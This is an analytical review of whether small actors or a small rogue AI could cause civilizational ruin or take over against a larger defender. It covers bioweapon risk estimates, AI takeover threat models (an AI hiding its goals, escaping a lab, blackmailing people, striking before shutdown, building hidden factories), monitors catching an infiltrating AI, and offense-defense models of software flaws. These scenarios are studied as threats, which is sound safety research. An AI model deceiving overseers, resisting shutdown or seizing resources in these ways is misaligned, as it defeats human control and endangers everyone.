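Sotos puts E at about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. He worries that biotechnology could raise it enormously. In PubMed, an index of medical research, he found more than 1.5 million names on papers about genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015, and almost 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. He thinks a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000. Even if P were 1 in 10 million, civilization would then have a 1 percent chance of ending within ten years and a median survival time of 700 years.

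Sotos also imagines hospitals employing a million people who engineer contagious viruses to treat patients. To keep the risk to 1 percent over ten years, P would have to be below 1 in a billion, which he suspects is impossible given human nature.

These estimates assume that somebody has discovered a civilization-ending technique that a trained geneticist could use. Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people engineer organisms today than write papers about genetics. His model also assumes that the weapon never fails and that its first use ends civilization. He notes that a good defense would reduce E, but only if it were ready before the attack. He would also count machine intelligences in E if they had such weapons.

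His boldest claim is that only one civilization in 10^24 would outlast 80 median lifetimes, which might explain why astronomers have found no others. The claim is much less convincing than the near-term estimates because it assumes that conditions stay the same throughout. If one civilization in a thousand found a complete defense, roughly that fraction could survive.

In an earlier model, which J. Cooper published in 2013 and Sotos describes, devastation comes long before extinction. Cooper imagined 10 billion people, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million of releasing a disease that killed about half the population. At first, they would release about 1,000 such diseases a year, so devastation would come almost immediately. But the population took 8,000 years on average to fall below 4,000, which Cooper counted as extinction, because each plague also killed many of the people who might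 have released the next one.

### Expert AI in the hands of rogue actors

So far, few of the people who wanted to cause mass destruction have known how. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that AI could give them that expertise. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a similar group with AI could do far more harm, because AI could guide it step by step through designing a pathogen, obtaining the materials to make it, and spreading it. AI could also let individuals attack power grids and water systems with a sophistication previously limited to states and highly skilled operatives. In the formula, AI would increase both n and the chance that an attempt succeeds.

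Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that AI often favors attackers in both biology and cybersecurity. Developing a cure takes longer than releasing a disease, and operators may leave the software that runs critical infrastructure unpatched for years. They would spread a technology freely if it favored defenders, but restrict it if it favored attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Yann LeCun takes the opposite position, that developers should publish their systems as widely as possible.

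They also treat states and rogue actors differently. Rival states can deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. Terrorists are less predictable, so governments must keep the capabilities from them, for instance by tracking AI chips and protecting the parameters of powerful models. Under this plan, several great powers could hold one another in check, but the world could not let everyone have the most dangerous tools.

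The same reasoning applies to AI that escapes human control. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable AI agent without safeguards. If the agent were an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, n would be the number of people with the hardware to run it.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) is more worried about what AI will discover. In *Which Future?*, he fears that a superintelligent AI would find "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity. He thinks that making AI obey its users would not solve this, because anyone who understands biology or physics deeply enough can use that knowledge to do harm. Developers might put safeguards on one system, but others would build systems without them. Nielsen regards a rogue superintelligence as a special case of this danger. He thinks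 superintelligence would very likely find such recipes, but he acknowledges that this is an intuition that people with different backgrounds often don't share.

### Does such a technology exist?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, computers and other means. He notes that many people in the technology industry think they are, but he had never seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these means. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly's 2012 claim that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage small actors do and found none. Sandberg estimated that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar, and noted that the heavier weapons also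 need large support teams.

The flat trend is good evidence against a steady rise in the power of individuals, but weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only one sudden exception. No one could have predicted Hiroshima from a graph of bomb damage up to 1944. If AI can replace much of a weapon's support team, an obstacle that explains the flat trend could also disappear.

Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme and unlikely scenarios call for more government and others for less, and they are very hard to weigh against each other. He thinks Bostrom should have looked for new dangers as well as new benefits in stronger governance.

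Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the urn metaphor because inventors don't draw technologies at random; each new technology builds on others. He proposes mapping which technologies are possible and what each one requires, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Bostrom partly agrees, since his proposal to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones requires some idea of what is coming. But such a map could also help someone who wanted to develop a black-ball technology.

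Ćirković's other main objection is that the apocalyptic residual can grow. The "Ye Wenjie effect" is named after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković argues that totalitarianism produces many such people, so heavy surveillance could create some of the attackers it was meant to catch. If surveillance stopped 90 percent of attacks but led ten times as many people to attempt them, the risk would not change. The novel illustrates the effect but is not evidence for it, and Ćirković does not estimate how large the effect might be.

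Ćirković adds that even a Type-1 attack would probably need a minimum number of people working together, which could greatly reduce the risk. If an attack needed five people, and each had a 20 percent chance of giving the plot away, only about a third of such plots would stay secret.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Calculations about many actors cannot settle the question, because they assume that n actors already have the weapon.

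Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, uses the name "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the rival view that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make its own end almost inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as they are. Nielsen argues that whether this view is right depends on accidents of history as well as the laws of physics. For example, whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends on which immune defenses people already have.

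He illustrates this with an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and a surface of magnesium sand. Fire would be unknown there, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, one of them could set the whole surface alight. Until then, the danger would have seemed absurd. Humanity could be in a similar position, although the example is not evidence that it is.

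### Ruin without a ruler

Even if such a technology exists, its user would not necessarily gain control of anything. Many members of the apocalyptic residual would die with everyone else. If hundreds of people acting separately each destroyed a city, none of them would govern what was left.

An attacker who survived and wanted to rule would have to live in the same vulnerable world. If 10,000 actors could use the weapon before the attack, any survivors among them could use it against the new ruler. Nielsen similarly argues that if superintelligent machines wiped out humanity, they would still have to worry about a newer, more powerful machine going rogue. A weapon that anyone can use is therefore a poor basis for lasting power, unless its first user can keep it from everyone else or is immune to its effects.

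## The view that a small rogue AI could win outright

Because an AI could be immune to a weapon that killed people, some writers think a rogue AI could start with a tiny share of the world's power and end up in charge, even with many other AIs trying to stop it.

### Why good AIs might fail to stop a bad one

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that powerful, well-behaved AIs would often fail to protect people from AIs that nobody controlled. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.)

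The argument starts from an imbalance between offense and defense. According to Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Byrnes is mainly concerned about a completely ruthless attack in which a misaligned AI sets off a full nuclear exchange before people have secured their networks and institutions. Such an AI would not need its own army if it could get existing armies to destroy each other.

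Defenders also face limits. People may not trust a good AI enough to let it protect them, responsible users may hesitate to use it aggressively, and it may lack resources. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would make up for these limits. The remaining options are drastic: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, building friendly AIs that people cannot correct, or setting up a huge defense system after a first AI catastrophe. Byrnes thinks people are unlikely to do any of these. Friendly AIs that people cannot correct would be free of their users' caution, but nobody could fix their goals if they were slightly wrong.

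Yann LeCun's prediction that good AIs will take down bad ones also assumes that good ones exist. In *Munk AI debate: confusions and possible cruxes* (2023), Byrnes points out that they won't exist if nobody has solved alignment. He warns in an earlier critique, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, that researchers could discover, and even publish, how to build selfish AIs before anyone knew how to build friendly ones. The majority would then have most of the world's computers but no powerful AI it could trust to defend it.

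### What the law lets a defender do

Barten and Martin (2025) add in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that a defensive AI would have to obey the law. It would act for a person, a company or a government, and its owners would be liable for what it did. A rogue AI could copy itself to any server it hacked, hire people with stolen money and manipulate others into helping.

The restrictions depend on who runs the defense. A private security company has few legal powers outside its clients' servers. Police can act only after someone breaks a law, and only on their own territory. An army or a secret service can act abroad, but the other country may treat that as an act of war. The rogue AI's owner may also refuse to shut it down, either seeing no danger or wanting it to take over. If a defensive AI broke the law to stop the rogue AI, the public might turn against the defender.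 Barten and Martin imagine a backlash so strong that the defensive AI would itself have to take over the world to continue.

Barten and Martin also list advantages a lawful defender might have, including money, staff, public credibility and help from the authorities. Governments can also change the law, though Barten and Martin warn that looser rules could be hard to pass and dangerous in themselves. Theft and hacking, which help a rogue AI grow, give the police grounds to act against it. The legal handicap therefore seems most serious before anyone recognizes the AI as a threat, or when it runs in a country that won't cooperate.

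### An early strike or a slow takeover

In Barten and Martin's slow scenario, companies and perhaps governments and armies come to depend on an AI that hides its real goals. The AI gains control of factories and robots, then strikes with biological weapons or a robot army while disabling what remains of the human military command.

The AI in the fast scenario, called a "blitz", can be less capable. It might be superhuman at hacking but only about as good as a person at long-term planning. After escaping from a laboratory, it attacks power, finance and communications, tries to get someone to make a known pathogen, and blackmails people on a large scale. Its plan is to survive in the chaos and then pay or blackmail people to build robots for it.

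Barten and Martin give three reasons why an AI might act now rather than wait for better odds: its developers may be about to shut it down, it may want something more limited than world control, or it may misjudge its chances. They quote the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model due for replacement within months may have to act at the first opportunity.

In the slow scenario, the AI would no longer be small by the time it attacked. The blitz is a better test of whether a small actor can win, but taking control in the chaos after the attack would be harder than the attack itself. The AI would have to rely on people it had bribed or threatened, while everyone else was looking for it.

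### Hide, build up and strike

Herd reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI is misaligned. Herd expects developers to succeed in making AIs that follow instructions, because that is easier than giving AIs good values and because the people in charge like power. The danger then comes from whoever gives the instructions.

The leading developers could try to prevent anyone else from building such an AI, but Herd thinks this would be risky or bloody, so they might not try. If they didn't, more and more people would have AIs that could improve themselves without human help. Eventually somebody would tell one to hide, build factories that could build more factories, make itself smarter and develop weapons until it had one that would work. If an ordinary factory was too easy to find, the AI could build underground or far from Earth. Herd lists possible attacks ranging from drone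 strikes on rival data centers to making the sun explode, including some that nobody knows how to carry out.

Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which whoever attacks first probably wins. Herd also expects the worst people to attack first, since decent people would hesitate to risk mass destruction.

One commenter objected that the owners of all the other AIs could increase their resources just as quickly. If both sides' resources grow at the same rate, the attacker's share stays the same. Herd replied that a ruthless attacker's resources would grow faster, because decent people would be reluctant to turn the moon, let alone the earth, into a weapons factory.

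Suppose, for example, that a hidden AI starts with a ten-thousandth of the majority's resources and doubles them every month.

| Majority's resources double | AI has 1% as much as the majority after | AI catches up after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every month | Never | Never |
| Every two months | 13 months | 27 months |
| Every year | 7 months | 14 months |

If the offense-defense balance were 1:100, the AI could strike once it reached 1 percent of the majority's size, while it was still a small actor. If the balance were even, it would have to stay hidden for about twice as long, and it would be as large as the majority when it struck. The commenter's objection is therefore right if the majority grows as fast as the AI, but if the majority grows more slowly, it has to find the AI before it is large enough to strike.

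Herd also answered that physics favors offense, since releasing a lot of energy is much easier than building something that can withstand a nuclear bomb. That is a reason to fear destruction, but it doesn't explain how the attacker would rule afterward. Herd accepted that the overall balance is unknown and that the scenario needs more careful thought.

Another commenter objected that if the first attack wins, the leading developers could also win by moving first, so stopping everyone else can't be as hard as Herd suggests. Herd replied that an attack can succeed and still be very bloody, which would deter decent people more than others. After the discussion, Herd came to think the first groups with such AIs would probably try to stop the rest despite the risk. Herd thought the world might survive for a while with a handful of these AIs under a few governments, but not indefinitely unless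 they found new ways to cooperate.

### Whether winning in one domain is enough

Defenders often rely on several imperfect layers of protection, hoping that each will stop what the others miss. If an attack has to get past four layers and each has an independent 80 percent chance of stopping it, the attack succeeds 0.16 percent of the time. But if the attacker finds a route that avoids three of the layers, the chance of success rises to 20 percent.

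Barten and Martin argue that the whole defense fails if an attacker can beat it in one domain, such as biology or hacking, and winning there is sufficient for takeover. They call this the "single domain theorem". It is nearly true by definition, because a domain is "sufficient for takeover" only if winning in it leads to takeover, so the dispute is over whether any such domain exists.

Proponents of this view give the example of an AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to fire again unless humanity obeys. This example doesn't settle whether a small rogue AI could win, because the AI would have to succeed at hacking, persuasion, operating a weapon and extortion. Defenders could stop it at any of these steps, and people might refuse to obey even if the defenders failed.

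It helps to separate the chance of winning in a domain from the chance that such a win leads to takeover. If an AI had a 90 percent chance of releasing a devastating pathogen, and a 5 percent chance of gaining control if it did, its chance of taking over this way would be 4.5 percent. The pathogen would still be a terrible danger.

Barten and Martin's table of domains is about the chance of winning. They call its estimates speculative.

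| Domain | Balance now | How AI could help attackers | How AI could help defenders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | Strongly offense-dominant | Designing new pathogens quickly | Fast detection, vaccines that spread by themselves |
| Cyber | Moderately offense-dominant | Finding and exploiting flaws, copying itself | Automatic patching, mathematical proofs that software is correct |
| Information, mass audience | Unclear, perhaps offense-dominant | Propaganda on a large scale | Checking claims, detecting manipulation |
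| Information, individuals | Unclear, depends on context | Arguments tailored to a person's weaknesses | AI advisers that warn of manipulation |
| Physical defense | Depends on context | Better drones, new weapons of mass destruction | Surveillance, stronger infrastructure, lasers |
| Economy | Uncertain | Gaining resources legally or illegally | Aligned AIs occupying important sectors first |

They think an extremely deadly bioweapon could plausibly be enough for takeover by itself. It could be enough for an AI that no longer needed people, since killing everyone would remove its human opponents, but not for one that still relied on human workers.

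Eli Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* offers a more general reason to expect a decisive weakness somewhere. The attacker chooses where to attack, so strong defenses in nine domains don't help if the attacker picks the tenth. Tyre's argument requires a form of attack that takes few resources or is easy to hide, and that favors either offense or the more intelligent side. One could judge whether drone warfare favors intelligence, for example, by asking how many extra drones the less intelligent of two AIs would need to win. If it needed only a few, the majority's greater resources would protect it, but if it needed a thousand times as many, they might not.

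Governments can restrict weapons that are expensive and conspicuous, as they have done with nuclear weapons. Tyre doubts this protection would last, because each new generation of AI could discover weapons that nobody had thought to ban.

A reader pointed out to Tyre that Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to conquer it. Similarly, German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany lost the war. Tyre was unsure what to make of this, but noted that Russia could destroy Ukraine with nuclear weapons if that were its aim.

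That reply better supports the claim that one domain can be enough for ruin than the claim that it can be enough for takeover. Russia's nuclear weapons, for example, haven't given it control of Ukraine. An AI that wanted only to eliminate future competitors might not care about ruling them, but it would still need a way to survive without them.

### What the AI would need

The view that a small AI could win outright depends on concealment, independent manufacturing and a defender that doesn't respond in time. Concealment matters most in Herd's scenario. A hidden factory needs power and raw materials and gives off heat, and any of these could reveal it. A commenter added that as more people acquired powerful AIs, more of them would be looking for anyone planning an attack. Herd agreed that universal surveillance, if people accepted it, might prevent hostile attempts indefinitely, but considers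 it a serious drawback unless it can preserve privacy.

Barten and Martin use an imaginary logistics AI called LogiCore-7 to illustrate how a defense might catch an infiltrator. The AI passes its safety tests, hides copies of itself in other systems and exploits small flaws in warehouse control software. Security monitors detect unusual encrypted traffic, and a separate system detects that the AI is using too much computing power. A crisis center puts the two warnings together, and people disconnect the AI before it can do much damage. The defense works because the monitors are independent of the AI and people act on the warnings quickly. The story doesn't show how often both conditions would hold.

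A small AI may find independent manufacturing harder than hiding. One of Herd's commenters noted that training a better AI would still require a large cluster of commercial chips, which is hard to assemble in secret, or the ability to make them, which is extremely difficult even for people. Herd accepted that this would delay the danger until robots were about as capable as human workers, but in 2024 expected such robots within ten years. Even an AI that wasn't trying to improve itself would eventually need replacement chips.

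Tyre quotes a shortcut proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins, then persuades someone to mix the proteins into a tiny factory that can build more advanced machines. Those machines use sunlight and air to copy themselves, and eventually kill everyone at once. If this were possible for a few hundred dollars, the AI wouldn't need large factories or years in hiding. Nobody has built anything like it. Without such a shortcut, a small AI would depend on human suppliers for a long time, giving people more chances to notice it and cut it off.

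Finally, the view requires defenders to be slow to adopt new technology. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress, argues that people often imagine attackers using 2030 technology against defenders who still act as they did in 2025. If the strongest AI could cover the world's fields and forests with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest could surely put sensors, germ-killing lamps and air filters in buildings by then. More speculatively, AI could work out how to adjust people's immune systems to a new pathogen as soon as someone discovered it.

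This is a good objection to any scenario in which only the attacker uses advanced AI. It assumes that the second-strongest AI is on humanity's side and that people trust it with the work, which Byrnes doubts. But letting an AI install air filters takes much less trust than letting it sabotage foreign laboratories, so distrust would probably hold back preventive attacks more than this kind of defense.

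## Whether a much larger defender leaves gaps a small attacker can use

A defender with 99 percent of the resources can still leave openings if it has too many places to guard or too little time to guard them. Garfinkel and Dafoe model the first problem, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the second.

### What happens when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe call their formula for an attacker's expected success, F(A, D), a contest success function, where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. They use it to ask how the attacker's prospects change when both investments grow at a fixed ratio. If the defender always invests R times as much as the attacker, the attacker's expected success is F(D/R, D), and one can raise D to see which side gains.

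"How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" models ground invasions and software attacks, and in both cases growth in the two sides' investment favors offense at first and defense later. For example, an attacker can walk around a half-built border wall, so finishing it more than doubles the defender's protection. France's Maginot Line covered only part of its eastern border, apparently in part because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army came through Belgium instead.

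In their invasion model, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it has to spread out, while the attacker can concentrate. Suppose a front has ten points, each with room for one unit of troops from each side, and attackers need a two-to-one advantage to break through. If each side has one unit in total, the attacker can send its whole army to one point, where it meets a tenth of a unit. It loses 0.2 units defeating those defenders, and the other 0.8 get through. If each side has two or three units, 1.2 units get through. With four units each, only 0.8 get through, and with five, none do, because the defender then has enough troops at every point to stop the attack.

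A small attacker does badly in this model unless the front is very long. If the defender's army is 99 times as large, the attacker can break through only if there are more than 198 points to guard, so that the defending force at each point is less than half the size of the attacker's army. A large advantage therefore protects a defender with a small attack surface (the points where someone could attack it). Deception can make the surface larger. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies spread false information about where they would land, which forced the German army to guard more of the coast.

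### Ten thousand software flaws

Large software systems can have far more weak points than a border does. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, the defender is everyone who wants to fix the flaws. The attacker gains a "zero day", a flaw unknown to the software's developers and users, whenever it finds one that the defender has missed. If the software has N flaws, and A and D are the two sides' efforts, the expected number of zero days is

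E = min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N.

Each unit of effort finds one flaw, so the attacker finds min(N, A) flaws. The rest of the formula is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. The formula assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that no new flaws appear, and that each side finds flaws at a constant rate until none are left.

Suppose there are 10,000 flaws and the defender always makes 99 times the attacker's effort.

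| Flaws the defender finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Zero days the attacker can expect | Balance for one zero day (attacker : defender) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1:99 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 1:900 |
| 5,000 | 51 | 25 | 1:2,500 |
| 9,000 | 91 | 9 | 1:900 |
| 9,900 | 100 | 1 | 1:99 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 0 | No effort is enough |

The attacker can expect at least one zero day whenever the defender has found between 1 and 99 percent of the flaws. The attacker does best when the defender has found half. At that point, anyone who can find two flaws can expect one of them to be new to the defender, so even an attacker with a thousandth of the defender's effort has a way in.

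The most zero days the attacker can expect is N/(4R), which is about 25 here. Doubling the defender's advantage would halve that maximum, but doubling the number of flaws would double it. With a million flaws, the same small attacker could expect as many as 2,500 zero days. With 10,000 flaws, the defender would have to make more than 2,500 times the attacker's effort to keep the expected number below one at every stage.

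An attacker who finds one zero day on average may still find none. When the defender has found 100 flaws, the attacker finds about one, and that flaw has a 99 percent chance of being new. When the defender has found 9,900, the attacker finds about 100, and the chance that at least one of them is new is about 63 percent.

This is a strong reason to doubt that a majority is safe just because it is much larger. But if the defender finds and fixes every flaw, even an equally powerful attacker gets nothing. Better AI tools act like more investment by both sides, because each can search more code for the same money. They would help attackers while coverage of the code was low and defenders once it was high enough.

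### Four conditions for the pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern, although it could also arise without them:

- Local defense superiority: an attack on any one point achieves almost nothing if the defender has covered that point as fully as it can.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can cover every point that fully.
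- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find at least one point where it has a real advantage.
- Aggregative success: the whole attack achieves something significant if it succeeds at even one point, and almost nothing if it fails everywhere.

The second condition probably fails for missile defense. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of hitting. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, so one hits the ship if the attacker fires four, and 100 hit it if the attacker fires 400. Increasing missiles and interceptors in proportion never starts to help the defender, unless it can surround the ship with a wall of interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it can, because the interceptors would get in one another's way, but they think swarms of defensive drones might be able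 to form such a wall.

Even so, a small attacker would gain little from this. If the ship could fire 99 interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor had only a 10 percent chance of hitting, about one missile in 34,000 would get through. An advantage in numbers is much more useful here than in the software example because the defender can see each missile and aim at it, while a software defender doesn't know which flaws the attacker has found.

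Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for later work. If a weapon did enormous harm despite the best possible defense, the first condition would not hold, and no amount of spending on that defense would make the defender safe.

### Shared discoveries, new flaws and slow repairs

Whether the two sides find flaws independently can matter more than how much larger the defender is. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) imagines a strong defensive AI that fixes a million flaws and a weaker offensive AI that finds a thousand. If both searched at random among two million flaws, the defender would have missed about 500 of the attacker's thousand. But if the stronger AI found every flaw the weaker one could, the defender would have fixed all thousand.

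The truth probably lies between these extremes. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the flaws found by different automated tools may overlap more than those found by different people, which would favor the defender. If the defender were certain to find 90 percent of the flaws the attacker finds, the peak in the table would fall from 25 zero days to 2.5. *vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, predicts a large overlap when both sides examine the same code with the same AI model. It adds that defenders often test software by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs, so attackers reduce the overlap by looking in parts of the code that they know nobody has fuzzed.

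New flaws help the attacker. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that companies keep adding features and that even a repair can introduce a new flaw. Suppose the defender has fixed all 10,000 flaws and an update then adds 400. By the time the defender has found 200 of the new flaws, an attacker making 1/99 of the effort will have found about two, and can expect one of those to be a zero day. Complete coverage therefore lasts only if the defender catches new flaws before releasing the software or finds them before the attacker can use them.

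Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until they install the fix. Suppose defenders have found 9,900 of the 10,000 flaws, but one company has installed only 70 percent of the fixes. About 31 of the attacker's 100 discoveries would then work against that company, compared with one if it had installed them all. The attacker may not have to search, since it can study a published fix to learn what was wrong with the old version.

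Murphy and Stone argue that many companies are in this position. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Such companies often invest little in defense because few attackers have targeted them so far. Murphy and Stone conclude that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is a poor guide to these companies' safety, because it matters only if defenders recognize the danger and respond in time.

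This seriously limits any argument based on the majority's total resources. A forecast that Murphy and Stone cite put world spending on cybersecurity at $213 billion in 2025, but money a bank spends on its own network does not protect a water company. The relevant D is the coverage of the system under attack. Shared software is an exception, because one repair can protect everyone who installs it.

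### A race between attack and defense

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has only one round, in which both sides make all their investments. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model is about who finishes first. In its simplest form, two AIs are each becoming powerful enough to attack or defend, and the second starts later than the first. An attack permanently disempowers a rival that hasn't completed a defense, and fails against one that has. Three lengths of time decide the outcome:

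- AT, the time it takes to plan and carry out an attack
- DT, the time it takes to plan and carry out a defense
- LT, the time by which the second AI lags behind the first

The first AI's attack succeeds if

AT < DT + LT.

The time each AI takes to become capable of attacking or defending doesn't matter, because the model assumes it is the same for both.

In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the second AI lags the leader by an average of 60 days (taking days as the unit), an attack takes 6 days to prepare and a defense takes 3. The leader can attack on day 6 and the second AI isn't safe until day 63, so the attack succeeds. In another example, the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defense still takes 3, so the second AI is safe on day 18, before the leader can attack. They let each time vary somewhat around its average and calculate that the leader's chance of winning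 is nearly 100 percent in the first example and about 0.3 percent in the second.

A small rogue AI may well be behind the majority's AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider an AI that lags behind its target, whose attack succeeds only if

AT + LT < DT.

The model's two actors are single AIs, but one can extend it by treating the majority as the leader. Suppose the majority is 60 days ahead and the rogue needs 6 days to attack, so the earliest it can strike is day 66. A defense that takes 3 days, or even 60, would be ready in time. But if the defense takes 90 days, perhaps because it requires new equipment in every hospital, the attack could come 24 days before it is ready. The majority also has to use its lead. If it waits until day 40 to begin a 30-day defense, it will finish on day 70, four days after the rogue can first strike.

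### What the timing model leaves out

In the model, a defender with 99 times the attacker's resources does no better than one with equal resources unless the extra resources shorten its defense time or lengthen its lead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that they leave out relative capability and suggest that a contest success function could add it. Much of the disagreement is over whether the majority can turn its resources into a faster defense, so picking a defense time without justifying it assumes part of the answer.

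Suppose a defense requires ten days of testing that nobody can speed up, plus 990 days of work that many teams can share. One team would need 1,000 days, 99 teams would need 20, and 990 teams would need 11. If both sides started at the same time, the defender with 990 teams would be ready for an attack that took 15 days, but no number of teams would be enough to be ready for one that took 8.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that attacks will often be quicker to prepare than defenses. They base this partly on research into software attacks, including Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that offense has the advantage when investment is low, so the two models aren't independent evidence that a small attacker can win. If defenders invested enough to pass the peak in the software model, this reason for expecting attacks to be quicker would weaken.

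Adding more AIs makes takeover harder, since an attacker that wants sole control must defeat every rival. If it has an independent 80 percent chance of defeating each of ten rivals, it has only about an 11 percent chance of defeating them all. This is much less reassuring about the risk of ruin, because one successful attack on something everyone depends on might be enough to cause it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also doubt that their model fits a conflict between AIs and humans, which they expect to look more like a conventional war than a single decisive hack.

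They also consider whether an AI would choose to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, living in peace at 10 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack if it thinks its chance of winning is above 10 percent. If peace were worth only 1 because its developers were about to shut it down, any chance above 1 percent would be enough. A lagging AI usually has good reason to defend itself instead, because the leader may strike first, but this matters less to an AI that expects to lose everything anyway.

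### What else tilts the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe three ways new technology can change an offense-defense balance. It can create a new form of conflict, as computers did. It can change how well a given investment works, as machine guns did for defenders in the First World War. Or it can change how much each side invests, including how many flaws it can find for the same money. They think people have paid too little attention to the third way, and expect it to matter more as AI and robots make it cheap to add software agents or weapons.

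Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, focus on the AI system itself. They list six factors that influence whether it mostly threatens or protects society:

- what the system can do
- who can use it
- how easily people can modify it
- how its developers release it and how it spreads
- what safeguards it has
- the political and legal setting

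Defenders can adapt an open-weight model, but attackers can remove its safeguards. Corsi and colleagues think offense often has a natural advantage, because exploiting a weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. Their list of factors is useful for checking that an analysis hasn't missed something, but they don't estimate how much each factor matters and leave measuring the factors to future research.

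Lohn collects nine arguments that offense has the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defense does, and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer about AI. Several of the arguments correspond to quantities in the two models.

| Argument in Lohn's lists | Side it favors | What it would change in the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers need only one success | Offense | One zero day may be enough |
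| Attackers choose whom to strike | Offense | The weakest useful target's coverage matters more than the average |
| Defense has more bureaucracy | Offense | Defense takes longer |
| Attackers must penetrate all defenses | Defense | One attack may need several zero days |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defense | Sharing discoveries raises coverage |
| Attack takes time | Defense | Defenders have longer to prepare or respond |

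Lohn explains that an attacker needs only one campaign to succeed, but has to get past every defense in that campaign. The American and Israeli Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, for instance, used four zero-day vulnerabilities.

High coverage is much more valuable when an attack needs several flaws. Suppose an attack must get through four layers of defense, each with a quarter of the 10,000 flaws, and the attacker divides its effort equally among them. When the defender has found half the flaws, the attacker can expect about six zero days in each layer and has roughly a 99 percent chance of getting through all four. When the defender has found 99 percent, the chance is about 0.2 percent, compared with 63 percent if one zero day were enough. Layers are therefore a poor substitute for finding flaws, but they make finding the last few much less important.

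### Measurements that would decide it

The most useful measurement would be the share of serious flaws that defenders have already fixed. An independent team could help estimate this by searching the same code. If the team finds 200 flaws and the defenders already knew about 150 of them, the defenders have probably found about 75 percent of the total. The estimate will be too high if both sides tend to find the same flaws, so the team should use different methods and a different AI model.

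Estimates of how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws differ widely. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports an older model, presented by a former Microsoft employee, Moussouris, in which their discoveries overlapped by 9 percent in young software and 0.8 percent in mature products. If those figures are the share of flaws found by attackers that defenders also found, and the discoveries were independent, defenders had found so few of all the flaws that more searching by both sides would have helped attackers.

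AI has probably raised coverage a great deal. *vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* gives a best guess that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code they were used to review. Coverage that high would be past the peak in the software model, so further progress would help defenders. But in the example with 10,000 flaws, the small attacker would still have 16 to 21 zero days, not far below the maximum of 25. The guess also excludes code that nobody has reviewed.

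Researchers would also need to know how quickly new flaws appear, how many an attack requires, and how long attackers and defenders take. The defenders' time runs until the last important system has the fix, since attackers can choose the slowest one. To find out whether a majority's size protects it, researchers could give some defenders several times as many staff and computers and see how much sooner they finish. If they finished only slightly sooner, outspending the attacker wouldn't be enough, and the majority would have to prepare earlier or remove the steps that extra resources can't speed up.

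## Whether a small actor could cause a civilization-ending pandemic

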